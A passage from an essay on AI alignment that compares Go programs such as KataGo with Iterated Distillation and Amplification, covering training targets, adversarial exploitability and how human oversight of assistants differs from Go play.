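Distillation should be easier in Go than in IDA's intended uses for several reasons. A program can easily generate millions of games, and the rules settle every result. Search also provides a better training target at almost every move. According to a Dwarkesh Podcast episode on rebuilding AlphaGo, this avoids a problem with training a language model on final results, which is determining which of more than 100,000 tokens led to the right answer. IDA would share this advantage only if amplified answers were better than the model's own, and DeepSeek could not achieve that at scale with tree search over text.

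Go programs should also be unusually hard to exploit. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* gives two reasons why the team chose them. Go is a two-player contest, so the programs are designed mainly to resist an opponent. They also search, and a search with unlimited time would find perfect play. A weakness that persists despite both advantages is a reason to expect weaknesses in systems whose developers had other priorities.

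Go is the harder case in other ways. An opponent chooses half the moves and can spend the game preparing a trap, whereas the designers of an IDA system can control much of what each copy of the model sees. One misjudged group can put a game of Go beyond recovery, but people often have time to correct an assistant's mistake, and they can keep the assistant away from decisions where they would not have time. KataGo also has to move or pass even when the position is unfamiliar, while an assistant can ask a question or hand the decision to a person. This helps only if the model recognises that it needs help, and KataGo usually stayed confident of winning until just before it lost the ring.
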